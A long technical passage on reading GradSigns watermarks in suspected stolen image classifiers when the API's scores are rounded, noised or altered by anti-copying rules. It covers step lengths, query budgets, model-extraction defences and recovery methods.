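The best step is then 8^(1/4)·√(σ/μ), or about 1.68√(σ/μ), which gives a typical error of 1.19√(σμ). The same image always gets the same rounded answer, so rounding error is not random. But Moré and Wild also tested their formula on 116 problems with repeatable numerical errors. They could not get a reliable curvature estimate for 16 of the noisiest. In 95 of the other 100, the chosen step did better than steps a hundred times shorter or longer.

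The verifier does not need to use exactly the best step length. Under Moré and Wild's formula, doubling or halving that length raises the typical error by about 46%, and a step ten times too long or too short multiplies it by about seven. They recommend erring on the long side, because the error from a long step varies less between measurements.

### Finding the step when the curvature is unknown

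An owner can measure the curvature in the original model, but the operator may have changed the copy. Shi and colleagues find a suitable step without a separate estimate of the curvature. They measure the loss at three points and compute

r = |J(x + 4h) − 4J(x + h) + 3J(x)| / 8ε

If the loss were a straight line and the scores were exact, the numerator would be zero. Curvature adds 6μh² to it and errors add at most 8ε, so r measures curvature relative to noise. At the best step, r is about 3. If r is below 1.5, the noise dominates and the method multiplies the step h by four. If r is above 6, the curvature dominates and the method divides h by four. Once it has found a step that is too short and one that is too long, it tries the midpoint, and repeats this until r is between 1.5 and 6. The final step is between about 0.4 and 1.5 times the best step.

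The method needs an estimate of ε, and guessing too high is safer because an overestimate makes the step somewhat too long, while an underestimate can keep the search from finishing. Running the method on all 384 carriers would take many evaluations, so a verifier could run it on a few carriers in several images and use a middle value from those runs for the rest.

A verifier can't always use the exact step in the formula, because pixel values have limited range and precision. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.95 can't be raised by 0.1. The verifier has to lower it by 0.1 instead and divide the change in score by −0.1. If the API accepts only ordinary 8-bit files, the step must also be a whole number of brightness levels. A step of 26 levels is 0.102, close enough to 0.1 that the rounding hardly matters.

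A two-sided measurement removes most of the curvature error. The verifier raises the pixel by h in one query, lowers it by h in another, and divides the difference in loss by 2h. Curvature affects both queries equally, so it cancels out. For two-decimal scores near 0.97, if the third derivative (the rate at which the curvature changes) is 1, the best step is 0.25 and the largest error falls from 0.14 to 0.03. This takes about twice as many queries, 768 per image instead of 385 for a watermark with 384 carriers.

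### The GradSigns rounding test

Aramoon and colleagues tested rounding on 64-bit watermarks in their three image classifiers. They rounded the scores to between one and four decimals and tried five step lengths from 0.00001 to 0.1. When rounding made the check fail at the standard step, a longer step made the watermark readable again, even with scores rounded to one decimal.

The longest step they tried is much shorter than the 0.45 in the table, so averaging across images probably explains much of the success with one decimal. Suppose a step lowers the true score by 0.04 for every image. If the images' scores are spread evenly between the points where rounding changes the result, about 40% of them will show a drop of 0.1 and the rest will show none, which gives the correct average of 0.04. The check also allows 20 wrong bits out of 64.

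This averaging fails if the model is very confident. If an image's score stays above 0.95, it rounds to 1.0 both before and after the step, so the measured slope is always zero. Aramoon and colleagues do not report how confident their models were. Watermark training may have helped by keeping scores away from 1, because it favors gradients that make the bits clear, and the loss has almost no gradient when the score is close to 1.

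A verifier can partly avoid the problem by choosing images that the model classifies less confidently. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For the same log-odds gradient, an image with a score of 0.70 therefore has ten times the loss gradient of one with 0.97. Rounding to two decimals changes the loss by up to 0.007 at 0.70 and 0.005 at 0.97, so the loss gradient is about seven times larger relative to the rounding error at 0.70. Because GradSigns stores its bits in the average gradient over the whole target class, the owner should first confirm on the original model that the chosen images still give the right bits.

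### Noise added to the input

An operator can also disturb the measurement by adding noise to each incoming image. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes this against attackers who estimate gradients to fool a classifier. The noise must be small enough to leave most predictions unchanged but large enough to distort the gradient estimate. A longer step makes that balance harder to strike, because the same noise is smaller relative to the deliberate change in the image.

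This probably explains the GradSigns result mentioned earlier, in which the watermark remained readable until input noise ruined the classifier. Aramoon and colleagues tested six noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.1. If all the input values of a CIFAR-10 image again have gradients of about the same size, g, the weakest noise changes the loss by about 0.055g. With 384 carriers, 50 images and a step of 0.1, this causes an error of about 1.3g in the sum that decides each bit. That sum is typically around 11g, so most bits would still be read correctly.

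Even noise of 0.01 would leave most of the bits readable at the longer step. The published result is therefore plausible if the researchers used a step near 0.1, as they did in their test of altered scores.

### The score-perturbation algorithm

Rounding is a mild form of interference, since the operator cannot choose the errors. Aramoon and colleagues also tested an operator who deliberately adds random errors to the top score while keeping the three most likely classes in order. Their algorithm has seven lines:

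1. It takes an image, the model, and the number of top classes whose order it must preserve, here M = 3.
2. It runs the model and obtains the true scores. In the car example, the highest is 0.97, the next two are 0.015 and 0.006, and the lowest is 0.0004.
3. It calculates the largest permitted shift τ. This is the smaller of two gaps, first minus second (0.955) and third minus last (0.0056), less a safety margin of 0.00001. Here τ is 0.00559.
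4. It draws a random shift φ, with every value between 0 and τ equally likely. Suppose that it draws 0.003.
5. It adds the shift to the lowest score, which rises from 0.0004 to 0.0034. The class moves from tenth place to fourth but stays below third.
6. It subtracts the same shift from the highest score, which falls from 0.97 to 0.967. The scores still sum to 1.
7. It returns the altered scores.

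The verifier used a step of 0.1. Aramoon and colleagues tested watermarks of 16, 32 and 64 bits on all three datasets. They made 50 verification attempts on each marked model, and the accuracy stayed above the threshold in every case.

The ordering rule makes this a weak attack on a confident model, because the rule permits less noise as the model's confidence rises. Here, the gap between the first and second scores would allow a large shift, but the third score is only 0.006, so the last class has little room to rise. The algorithm also adds less noise than it could. Randomly applying either no shift or the full τ would produce about 1.7 times as much noise under the same rule.

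### Why independent noise averages out

If the operator draws a new random shift for every query, some measured gradients will be too large and others too small. Most of these errors cancel when the verifier adds up many measurements. The average shift does no harm either, because it affects both losses about equally and disappears when the verifier subtracts one from the other.

The size of the remaining error follows in four steps, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each computed loss:

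- The difference between two noisy losses has a variance of 2σ².
- Dividing the difference by h divides the variance by h², which gives 2σ²/h² for one gradient.
- Averaging over s images divides this by s.
- Each bit adds up |C| gradients, each multiplied by a key entry K. If K is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the average of K² is 1/3, so the variance of the sum is 2|C|σ²/(3sh²).

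The typical error in the sum is the square root of this variance:

E = (σ/h)·√(2|C|/3s)

In practice, the verifier queries each unchanged image only once and uses the result for all carriers, so the errors in the individual gradients are not fully independent. The formula still holds on average over random keys. The shared query causes half of the variance, so it is worth repeating. With 50 images and 384 carriers, querying each unchanged image ten times instead of once adds 450 queries to the original 19,250 and reduces the error by about a quarter.

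For the car example, a shift spread evenly between 0 and 0.00559 has a standard deviation of 0.00161. Dividing by the reported score of about 0.967 gives σ = 0.00167 for the loss. With the 384 carriers and 50 images that GradSigns uses for a 64-bit CIFAR-10 watermark, the square root in the formula is 2.26, and the error is

- 0.038 with h = 0.1
- 38 with h = 0.0001

The watermarked sums in the earlier three-carrier example were 0.152 and −0.198. Errors of 0.038 would almost never change the sign of sums that size, but errors of 38 would make every bit essentially random. These figures treat every image like the car example, and Aramoon and colleagues do not report the size of their real sums. Still, the calculation shows why their result depended on the longer step.

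The formula leaves out the error from curvature, which averaging over more images does not remove. If every carrier has a curvature of about μ, the curvature errors add up to a typical error of ½hμ√(|C|/3) in each sum under the random key. With μ = 1 and h = 0.1, that is 0.57, far more than the noise. Since the real watermarks were readable at this step, their curvature was probably much smaller or their sums larger.

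Setting the two errors equal gives the best step for the whole check:

h ≈ 1.68·√(σ/(μ√s))

This is the formula of Moré and Wild with σ divided by √s. The number of carriers drops out because it affects both errors equally. Averaging over more images reduces the noise, so the best step is shorter. In the car example with μ = 1, the best step would be about 0.026 instead of 0.1.

Two-sided measurement helps here too. At h = 0.1, it removes nearly all of the curvature error, and it halves the noise error to 0.019 because the two queries are twice as far apart.

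Repeating a query reduces only the noise that changes from one query to the next, whereas using new images also reduces the effect of natural variation between images. Shao and colleagues saw a similar limit with ZeroPrint, where raising the number of repeats from 20 to 30 or 40 gave little further improvement.

### When only the top label has to stay the same

An operator who cares only about the predicted label can add far more noise. In the car example, the algorithm could move up to 0.4848 from the "car" score to the lowest score before the two scores tied at 0.4852. If the shift is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and this limit, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.198, about 120 times the noise that the three-label rule allowed.

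The error in each sum rises to about 4.5 at h = 0.1, so a sum of 0.15 would have the right sign only about 51% of the time. Aramoon and colleagues did not test this case, so their experiment shows only that GradSigns survives noise that preserves the order of the top three labels.

Averaging could in principle overcome the larger noise too, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of measurements. Restoring the original precision would therefore take about 14,000 times as many queries, or some 270 million. Even reducing the error to 0.15, about the size of the sums in the example, would take 17 million.

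Measuring each bit directly would be much cheaper. As the previous section explained, the verifier can move all the carriers at once in proportion to one row of the key, so that the change in loss gives the whole sum. Noise then enters each sum through two queries per image instead of several hundred, and the error is

E = (σ/h)·√(2/s)

For 384 carriers this is about 11 times smaller. Reducing it to 0.15 would take 348 images or repeats with 65 queries each. That is about 23,000 queries, close to the number the ordinary GradSigns check needs. But changing hundreds of pixels by up to 0.1 alters the image much more than changing one, so the curvature error could be large, and two-sided measurements would be advisable. Aramoon and colleagues did not test this method.

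Defences against other kinds of attack already add noise of this size. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random number for each query. This preserves the order of the classes, and therefore the predicted label, but can change the scores a great deal. If the multiplier were uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, the top score in the car example would vary between 0.69 and 0.997. The standard deviation of the loss would be about 0.1, or 60 times that of the GradSigns test.

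Dashtbani and colleagues found that their defence greatly reduced the success of score-based attacks and made attacks harder for those who average repeated answers. The defence has not been tried on GradSigns. Averaging would give the verifier the gradient of the average distorted loss, which may differ in size from the original gradient.

### Why the outlook is worse for attackers

Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, are much more pessimistic about averaging. They studied attackers who estimate gradients to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. By their calculation, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the scores would multiply the queries needed by about 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and by about 90 billion on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They argue that longer steps would make the attacker's gradients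 too inaccurate, and that averaging would require an unrealistic number of repeated queries.

The difference comes mainly from which score each party reads. The attacker wants to raise the score of a wrong class, which averaged about 0.001 in the CIFAR-10 model, so noise of 0.01 is ten times as large as the score itself. The verifier reads the score of the correct class, and if that score is 0.97, the same noise is only a 1% error. The verifier can also use a step of 0.1, a hundred times the attacker's 0.001, because the check needs only the signs of the sums and can tolerate some mistakes.

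This advantage depends on the choice of images. If the model gives an image's correct class a low score, the verifier has the same problem as the attacker and should leave that image out. It is also better to average repeated scores for an image before taking the logarithm, because averaging the logarithms introduces a bias that grows as the score gets smaller.

Aithal and Li also found that rounding and output-dependent noise protect a model less well than independent random noise. By contrast, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that determined attackers can average random noise away, so they alter the scores by a fixed rule. Repeating queries does not remove this kind of error, so a verifier needs different methods for it.

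### Trying several step lengths

If a verifier who does not know the best step length tries several and counts the check as passed when any of them works, an unrelated model has several chances to pass by luck. With a 64-bit watermark and a threshold of 44 matching bits, an unrelated model passes a single reading with a probability of 0.18%. With five step lengths, its probability of passing at least once can be as high as 0.92%, about three times the 0.3% limit that Aramoon and colleagues set.

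The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of attempts. With five attempts, each must have a false-positive rate of at most 0.06%:

| Bits | Matches required, one attempt | Highest false-positive rate if used for five attempts | Matches required, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 1.05% | 15 |
| 32 | 25 | 0.53% | 26 |
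| 64 | 44 | 0.92% | 46 |

The correction requires only one or two extra bits. It remains valid even if the attempts are related, as they usually are when they measure the same gradients. The actual false-positive rate is then lower than the limit.

Every attempt adds to the chance of a false match, including attempts with different sets of images and repeats after a failure. If heavy noise makes each bit of a reading as random as a coin toss, a verifier who repeats the 64-bit check with the uncorrected threshold has a 50% chance of at least one false match within about 375 attempts.

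It is better to choose the step without looking at the bits. Shi and colleagues' method uses only the losses, so it gives no information about whether the model matches the secret key. A verifier who uses it to choose one step, and then reads the watermark once, needs no correction for multiple attempts. Averaging the readings from several steps into one set of sums also counts as a single attempt, as long as the verifier chooses the steps and their weights in advance.

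### A procedure for the verifier

The following procedure combines these results. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Prepare on the original model.** Choose images of the target class that the model classifies correctly but without extreme confidence. Compute the exact gradients, check that they give the right bits, and record the typical size S of the sums. Then round the original's scores or add noise to them, to see which step lengths still work.
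2. **Measure the noise in the suspect model.** Send five images 20 times each. If the answers vary, the standard deviation of the loss for the same image is σ. If they are identical and have few decimals, a reasonable value is σ = u/(3.46p), where u is one unit in the last decimal place and p is the score. Identical answers with many decimals do not prove that the scores are genuine, because the operator may be altering them by a fixed rule or storing earlier answers.
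3. **Choose the step.** Estimate the curvature on a few carriers, or use the three-point method, and lengthen the step slightly if in doubt. Keep every pixel between 0 and 1. If the query budget allows, measure in both directions.
4. **Choose the number of images and repeats.** For an error no larger than S, one-sided measurements require a total of n = (2|C|/3)·(σ/(hS))² images, counting each repeat as another image. Two-sided measurements require a quarter as many, although each takes about twice the queries. Add new images before repeating old ones, and never use fewer than the undistorted check needs.
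5. **Fix the test in advance.** Write down the step, the images, the number of repeats and the threshold, then read the bits once. If more than one attempt is necessary, raise the threshold accordingly.

If the error equals S, about 84% of the bits should be correct, and an otherwise intact 64-bit watermark would pass almost every time. For example, suppose the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to scores of about 0.97, the step is 0.1, and the sums of a watermark with 384 carriers are around 0.15. One-sided measurements would need 121 images and about 46,600 queries. Two-sided measurements would need 31 images to overcome the noise, but GradSigns needs 50 on CIFAR-10 even with accurate scores, so they would take 38,400 queries.

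If the measurement requires more queries than the budget allows, the verifier should switch to a check that needs less precise scores. A failed reading with too few queries is not evidence that the model is unrelated, because a perfect copy would probably fail too.

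## Detecting and correcting scores altered by a rule

Averaging repeated answers does not remove an alteration that follows a fixed rule, as in the defence of Javeri and colleagues. The damage to a gradient watermark depends on the rule. If a higher true score always leads to a higher reported score, each image's gradients change only in size, but if it sometimes leads to a lower one, some gradients reverse sign. A verifier who works out the rule can often correct for it, and having the original model makes this much easier.

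### How a rule changes the measured gradient

Let p be the true score of the correct class, and suppose the operator reports g(p) instead. The true loss is J = −ln p, while the verifier computes J′ = −ln g(p). Their gradients with respect to the input are

∇J = −∇p / p

∇J′ = −g′(p)·∇p / g(p)

The first equation gives ∇p = −p·∇J. Putting this into the second gives

∇J′ = [p·g′(p) / g(p)] · ∇J

The factor in brackets is a single number for each image, so it scales the gradients at all of that image's carriers equally and reverses them if it is negative.

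The table applies two rules to a two-class classifier. With blending, the reported score is 60% of the true score plus 40% of an even guess of 0.5, so g(p) = 0.6p + 0.2. The reverse sigmoid, which IBM researchers designed as a defense against model copying, uses settings chosen for illustration (β = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 in the formula given later).

| True score | Reported, blending | Factor, blending | Reported, reverse sigmoid | Factor, reverse sigmoid |
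|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.64 | 0.565 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.71 | 0.683 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.73 | 0.725 | 0.34 |
| 0.94 | 0.764 | 0.74 | 0.731 | 0.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.782 | 0.74 | 0.725 | −0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.75 | 0.704 | −2.72 |

Blending is an increasing rule, so all its factors are positive. It can still flip a bit because GradSigns averages over many images and the factors differ between them. For example, if an image with a true score of 0.97 contributes 0.100 to the sum for one bit and an image with a true score of 0.60 contributes −0.110, the average is −0.005, which reads as 0. After blending, the contributions are about 0.074 and −0.071, and the average is 0.002, which reads as 1. This can happen only when the contributions nearly cancel, since the largest factor in the table is less than 20% larger than the smallest.

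The reverse sigmoid does more harm because its reported score rises until the true score reaches 0.94 and then falls, which reverses the gradients for every image above 0.94. If all the verifier's images scored above that point, a perfect copy would give the wrong value for nearly every bit. An unrelated model would get about half the bits right, so an almost complete mismatch is as strong a sign of copying as an almost complete match. With a 64-bit watermark, a verifier can decide in advance to accept at least 45 matches or at least 45 mismatches. An unrelated model passes that test 0.16% of the time, still below the 0.3% limit that Aramoon and colleagues set.

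A longer step solves the problem of rounding but helps less here. Suppose an image has a true score of 0.97 and a true slope of 0.5 at one carrier. With a tiny step, the verifier measures a slope of −0.35. A step of 0.1 lowers the true score to 0.923, on the other side of the peak, and the measured slope is −0.07. The sign is correct once the step exceeds about 0.15, which takes the true score below 0.90, but the measured slope is still far too small. It is 0.05 with a step of 0.2 and 0.19 with a step of 0.5.

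Choosing less confident images works better. As the previous section explained, if two images have the same log-odds gradient, their loss gradients are proportional to 1 − p. After the reverse sigmoid, an image at 0.80 contributes 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 units to the average, and one at 0.99 contributes 0.01 × −2.72 = −0.027. It would take more than four images at 0.99 to cancel one at 0.80.

With more than two classes, a rule usually has to rescale the scores to sum to 1, so each reported score depends on all the true ones. The formula above is then incomplete, and an image's gradients can change direction as well as size and sign. In the ten-class car example, the reverse sigmoid with the same settings gives reported scores of 0.20 for "car" and between 0.08 and 0.09 for the other nine classes, in the reverse of their true order. If those nine true scores rise in proportion as the true score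 for "car" falls, the factor for this image is about −1.5.

The worst rule for a verifier is a flat one. If the operator reports 0.95 for every image whose true score is above 0.9, the factor is zero for all those images and no correction can recover the gradient.

### Noise tied to the input

An operator can also make noise repeatable by using the input as the random seed. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this as a defence against copying, adding Gaussian noise to the logits sent to suspicious accounts. It proves that when each query gets fresh noise, no method of recovering one input's logits has a lower worst-case error than averaging the results of repeated queries, which divides the squared error by the number of repeats. When the noise depends on the input, repeated queries return identical results, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

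In their experiment on CIFAR-100, a copy trained on scores with fresh noise reached 50.0% accuracy. When the copier averaged 16 answers per image, accuracy rose to 60.4%, practically the same as the 60.5% of a copy trained on clean scores. When the noise was seeded, averaging 16 answers gave 50.3% accuracy.

Seeding hinders a gradient check less. An image and a copy with one pixel changed are different inputs, so each gets its own noise, and the errors still average out across carriers and images. Repeating the unchanged image no longer helps, but the verifier can send copies that differ by one brightness level in a pixel that is not a carrier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates defeat their seeding. The operator could instead seed the noise with a coarse version of the image, so that near-duplicates share the same noise. But then the two queries for a gradient usually share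 it too, and most of it cancels when the verifier subtracts one loss from the other.

### Rules designed against model copying

Most known rules for altering scores come from research on protecting models from copying. That research assumes that the operator is honest and that the person sending queries is trying to steal the model by distilling it. But the operator of a stolen model can use the same rules against the model's owner.

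The reverse sigmoid comes from Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. It reports

g(p) = α·[p − β·(s(γ·s⁻¹(p)) − ½)]

where s is the sigmoid function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The constant β sets the size of the change and γ its shape, while α rescales the scores to sum to 1 (with two classes, α is always 1). Lee and colleagues wanted a curve with humps, because two true scores can then produce the same reported score. In the table, 0.90 and 0.97 both become 0.725. With K classes, a thief who tries to invert the rule may face up to 2ᴷ combinations for each image.

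In a CIFAR-10 test, the protected model's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, while a copy trained on its altered scores reached 36%. A copy trained only on the labels did much better, agreeing with the original on 78% of images after 19,200 queries. Reaching that level with clean scores took 4,800 queries, so the defence roughly quadrupled the number of queries a thief needed.

Later defences choose how to alter the scores for each query according to the harm the change would do to a thief's training. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, report that their defence multiplied the thief's error rate by up to 85. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) explains that in this defence the operator reports a weighted average of the true scores and a set of poisoned scores, chosen to turn the update to the copy's weights as far as possible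 from its correct direction.

*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) introduced gradient redirection, which makes that choice faster and pushes the thief's updates in a direction the operator picks. The operator does not know the thief's network, so the method uses a substitute network to rank the classes by how much raising each score would push the updates in that direction. It then moves probability to the top-ranked class, up to a fixed limit, taking it from the lowest-ranked classes first. In one CIFAR-10 test, the method raised the copy's error rate from 9.0% to 16.4% and the protected model's own by one percentage point.

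Both methods are designed to distort gradients with respect to the *weights* of the thief's network. They may not damage the gradients that a GradSigns verifier measures, which are with respect to the *input* of the operator's network. Suppose gradient redirection moves 0.1 of probability in the car example. If it takes it all from "car", the reported score falls from 0.97 to 0.87 and the factor is 0.97/0.87 = 1.11, which is harmless. If it gives the 0.1 to "car", the score reaches the maximum of 1 and stays there, so the measured gradient is zero. If the ranking changes between two neighbouring images, the reported score can jump from 0.87 to 1, which would ruin that measurement.

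These are calculations from the published rules. None of the three defences has been tested on watermark verification. In the closest experiment, Mazeika and colleagues used gradient redirection to plant a new watermark in a thief's copy. They had full access to the thief's network.

### Recovering the clean scores

Researchers have taken the role of a model thief and tried to undo such alterations. In an early attempt, Lee and colleagues trained a small network on 16,670 pairs of clean and altered outputs to reverse their own rule. The network recovered some of the lost information, but a copy trained on the repaired scores agreed with the original model on only 22% of images.

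A later method, D-DAE, doesn't require knowing the defence in advance. According to *QUEEN* (2024), the thief first uses classifiers to identify the operator's defence. The thief then trains several substitute models, whose clean scores are known, and uses them to train a generative network that turns altered scores back into clean ones.

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tests its defence against recovery methods designed to exploit knowledge of the rule. One of these, partial Bayes, samples possible clean scores and builds a lookup table from them, which the thief uses to estimate the clean scores from the reported ones. Another, D-DAE+, uses the same table to train D-DAE's generative network. The paper reports that its defence withstood adaptive attacks significantly better than earlier defences, with less loss of usefulness.

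These methods have not been tested on watermark verification either, and they may not work there even if they help a thief copy a model. Suppose the reverse sigmoid reports 0.725 and the true score is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.97. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, 0.935, which may be good enough for training a copy. But when the reported score falls slightly, one candidate falls and the other rises, so their average hardly changes and much of the gradient disappears.

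A verifier can do better by scoring the same image with the owner's original and using that score to choose between the candidates. If the original gives 0.97, the higher candidate is probably right. The factor is then −0.71, and dividing the measured slope of −0.35 by it gives the true slope of 0.5. The verifier should leave out images with scores near 0.94, because their factor is close to zero and dividing by it would magnify small errors.

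A correction that uses the original in this way can't put the owner's watermark into an unrelated model if it multiplies all of an image's gradients by the same number and the verifier chooses that number without looking at the key or the bits. Each bit of the unrelated model then still has a one-half chance of matching, because the key is random. A restoration network that receives the image as well as the reported scores is riskier. If the verifier trains it to reproduce the original's scores, it may also reproduce the original's gradients and therefore the watermark.

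Another recovery method, the smoothing attack, averages the scores for several altered versions of an image (*Neural Honeytrace*, 2025). Averaging reduces noise tied to the input but does not invert a fixed rule. A verifier also cannot shift or flip the image freely, because that moves its contents away from the secret carrier positions.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) considers attackers who see only a language model's text, not its scores. They paraphrase its protected answers, or translate them into French and back, before training a copy on them. The benchmark then measures how much evidence of the copy's origin remains. This tests whether a mark passes into a distilled copy, but doesn't test whether a verifier can read a mark through altered scores.

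### When the owner alters the output

The same idea can protect a watermark. Some owners of image generators use an encoder network to hide a small picture, the mark, in every generated image. A matching decoder network extracts the mark, and the owner may offer the decoder as a public API so that others can check images. A thief can then train a third network, a remover, to edit images so that the decoder returns a blank white picture. This training needs the decoder's gradients, which the thief can estimate by querying the API.

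An, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Decoder Gradient Shield*, therefore alter what the decoder returns. If W is the true mark and Z is the decoder's actual output, the API reports

Z* = −PZ + (P + I)W = W − P(Z − W)

Here P is a positive definite matrix and I is the identity matrix. The rule moves any deviation to the opposite side of the true mark. Suppose one pixel of the mark has a brightness of 0.30, where white is 1, and P multiplies this pixel's value by 0.1. If the remover raises the decoder's actual output to 0.31, the API reports 0.299. The remover has made progress, but its training penalizes the change because the reported value has moved away from white. The API applies the rule only when the output closely resembles the mark, and otherwise returns the actual output.

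The 2025 tests used greyscale photographs, with one model that removes rain and another that changes artistic style. The watermark remover's loss fell almost to zero without the shield but hardly changed with it. With the shield, the decoder could still extract the mark after the attempted removal. The thieves also tried to disrupt the defence by processing the reported output. The mark survived in every image except in the style task with very heavy noise, where it survived in 58% of images.

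A follow-up paper, *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to colour images and text-to-image generation, and added two versions of the shield, one that disturbs the decoder's input and one that disturbs an inner layer. Without a shield, the remover's loss fell to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹². With any of the three shields, it stayed near 10⁻², and the mark survived in every image. These tests favoured the thief, who received the gradients directly instead of having to estimate them.

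A thief who suspects the trick can reverse the sign of the gradients. To limit the benefit, An and colleagues make the numbers in P tiny, so that learning is extremely slow even in the right direction. In the 2026 tests, the output shield resisted sign reversal when these numbers were 0.00001 or less. Changes that small would be lost if the API returned ordinary 8-bit images, so the shield would then do little more than return the stored mark.

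The 2025 paper names a more basic weakness. A thief who knows P and W can calculate the hidden output exactly:

Z = −P⁻¹Z* + (I + P⁻¹)W

Guessing that P is the identity matrix did not work in either paper's tests, but better guesses might. The shields also do not protect against a thief who trains a separate decoder and never queries the real one.

No one has tested this method on the scores of a suspected copy. If an operator applied it to those scores, the shrinking would be harder to overcome than the reversal. GradSigns uses only signs, so the verifier could account for the reversal by looking for a near-complete mismatch. But with a factor of 0.00001, a true fall of 0.05 in the score would appear as a rise of 0.0000005, which few APIs would report.

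### Tests for altered scores

Before correcting anything, a verifier has to find out what kind of alteration is present. Four tests help, and each has blind spots.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same image several times | Fresh noise, if the answers differ | Fixed rules, noise tied to the input, stored answers |
| Look for a decimal grid | Rounding, if all scores are multiples of, say, 0.01 | Smooth rules, and rounding disguised by rescaling or invented extra digits |
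| Change one pixel by one brightness level at a time | Noise tied to the input and rules with thresholds, if the score jumps | Smooth rules, including the reverse sigmoid |
| Compare the scores with those of the owner's original | Smooth rules, if the pairs of scores lie close to a curve | Rules hidden by heavy retraining of the copy |

Rescaling rounded scores so that they sum to 1 only partly hides the rounding. If the rounded scores are 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01, they sum to 0.99, and rescaling turns them into about 0.9798, 0.0101 and 0.0101. None of these is a multiple of 0.01, but the largest is still exactly 97 times each of the others. Ratios of small whole numbers in image after image would be a clear sign of rounding.

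The pixel test works because most image classifiers respond smoothly to small changes. In the car example, with a slope of 0.5, raising the pixel by one level of an 8-bit image lowers the true score by about 0.0019. If the operator subtracted a seeded amount between 0 and 0.0056 from each score, the reported score would go up instead of down in about one step out of five. However, a quantized model may also produce small jumps even when nobody has altered its scores.

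The verifier sends the same images to the suspect model and the original, and plots one set of scores against the other. The images should cover a wide range of confidence and come from classes other than the GradSigns target class. If the suspect is a close copy whose scores are altered by a simple rule, the points should lie near a curve, and a peak in that curve shows where the gradients reverse. If the suspect is unrelated, the points should be widely scattered. A heavily fine-tuned copy may also produce scatter, so scatter doesn't rule out copying.

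Softmax temperature is the easiest rule to recognise and undo, because it divides the logarithm of the ratio between any two scores by the same number. A temperature of 2 lowers the score for "car" from 0.97 to 0.69, and the ratio of that score to the score for class 2 falls from about 65 to 8, its square root. If every other ratio has also become its square root, the verifier can recover the original scores by squaring the reported scores and rescaling them to sum to 1.

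As with step lengths, the verifier should settle on one correction before reading any watermark bits, because every extra attempt raises the false-positive rate.

### Undoing the GradSigns perturbation

Aramoon and colleagues tested a random perturbation that subtracts an amount from the highest score and adds the same amount to the lowest. The sum of the two scores therefore stays the same, which a verifier can exploit.

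Suppose the operator moves 0.004 in the car example. The score for "car" falls from 0.97 to 0.966, and the score for class 10 rises from 0.0004 to 0.0044. Then

0.97 + 0.0004 = 0.966 + 0.0044 = 0.9704

Class 10 now ranks fourth, so the verifier cannot find the other altered score by taking the lowest. The verifier can find it by sending the image again. If the operator moves 0.001 the second time, the two altered scores are 0.969 and 0.0014, while the other eight have not changed. If the noise is tied to the input, the verifier can send a near-duplicate image instead, with almost the same result.

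Once the verifier knows which two scores the operator altered, they can use the sum of those scores, 0.9704, to narrow down the true score for "car". Class 10 originally had the lowest score, and the lowest unaltered score is 0.0007 (class 9), so the true score for class 10 must be between 0 and 0.0007. The true score for "car" is therefore between 0.9697 and 0.9704.

The verifier can measure the gradient without even that estimate by using −ln(0.9704), the loss computed from the sum, in place of the loss for "car". Suppose again that the true slope is 0.5 and that, as "car" falls, the other nine scores rise in proportion to their size. Class 10 then gains 0.0004/0.03, or about 1.3%, of what "car" loses. The slope measured from the sum is 0.493, which is within 2% of the true slope and free of the random noise.

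This method also works when the operator preserves only the top label and moves scores by as much as 0.4848. Restoring the original precision by averaging would take about 270 million queries, as calculated in the previous section. Using the sum, the verifier needs only the usual 19,250 queries, plus a few to identify the altered classes. Nobody has tried the method on a real GradSigns model.

The method is also easy to block. If the API reports only the top three scores, the score raised under the original rule is not among them. The method also fails if the operator spreads the shift over all nine other classes, because then no pair of scores has a constant sum. The verifier would have to return to averaging or use a check that needs less precise scores.

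### Why altered scores are not proof of theft

Even a clear finding that an operator alters scores is little evidence of where the model came from, because honest providers may alter scores to defend against copying. Mazeika and colleagues described reporting only a small part of a model's scores as a basic defence of this kind, and noted in 2022 that OpenAI and AI21 Studio did so. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes output perturbation among the available defences.

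Protecting privacy is another legitimate reason to alter scores. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) considers softening scores or adding noise to them to defend text classifiers against both copying and attacks that infer private attributes from a model. In its experiments, neither alteration was very effective against copying, and in one case raising the softmax temperature to 5 produced a better copy than the original scores did. An honest provider may use such a defence anyway, so its poor results do not make its use suspicious.

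The verifier's own queries may cause the alteration. According to *D-ADD* (2025), altering every answer limits how strong a defence can be, because honest clients need useful results. Some providers may therefore alter only the answers to suspicious accounts, as proposed by Wang and colleagues, who accept that this will sometimes affect innocent users. A GradSigns check sends thousands of nearly identical images from what may be a single account, so an honest provider could easily mistake it for an attempt to copy the model.

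## Checks that demand an exact match

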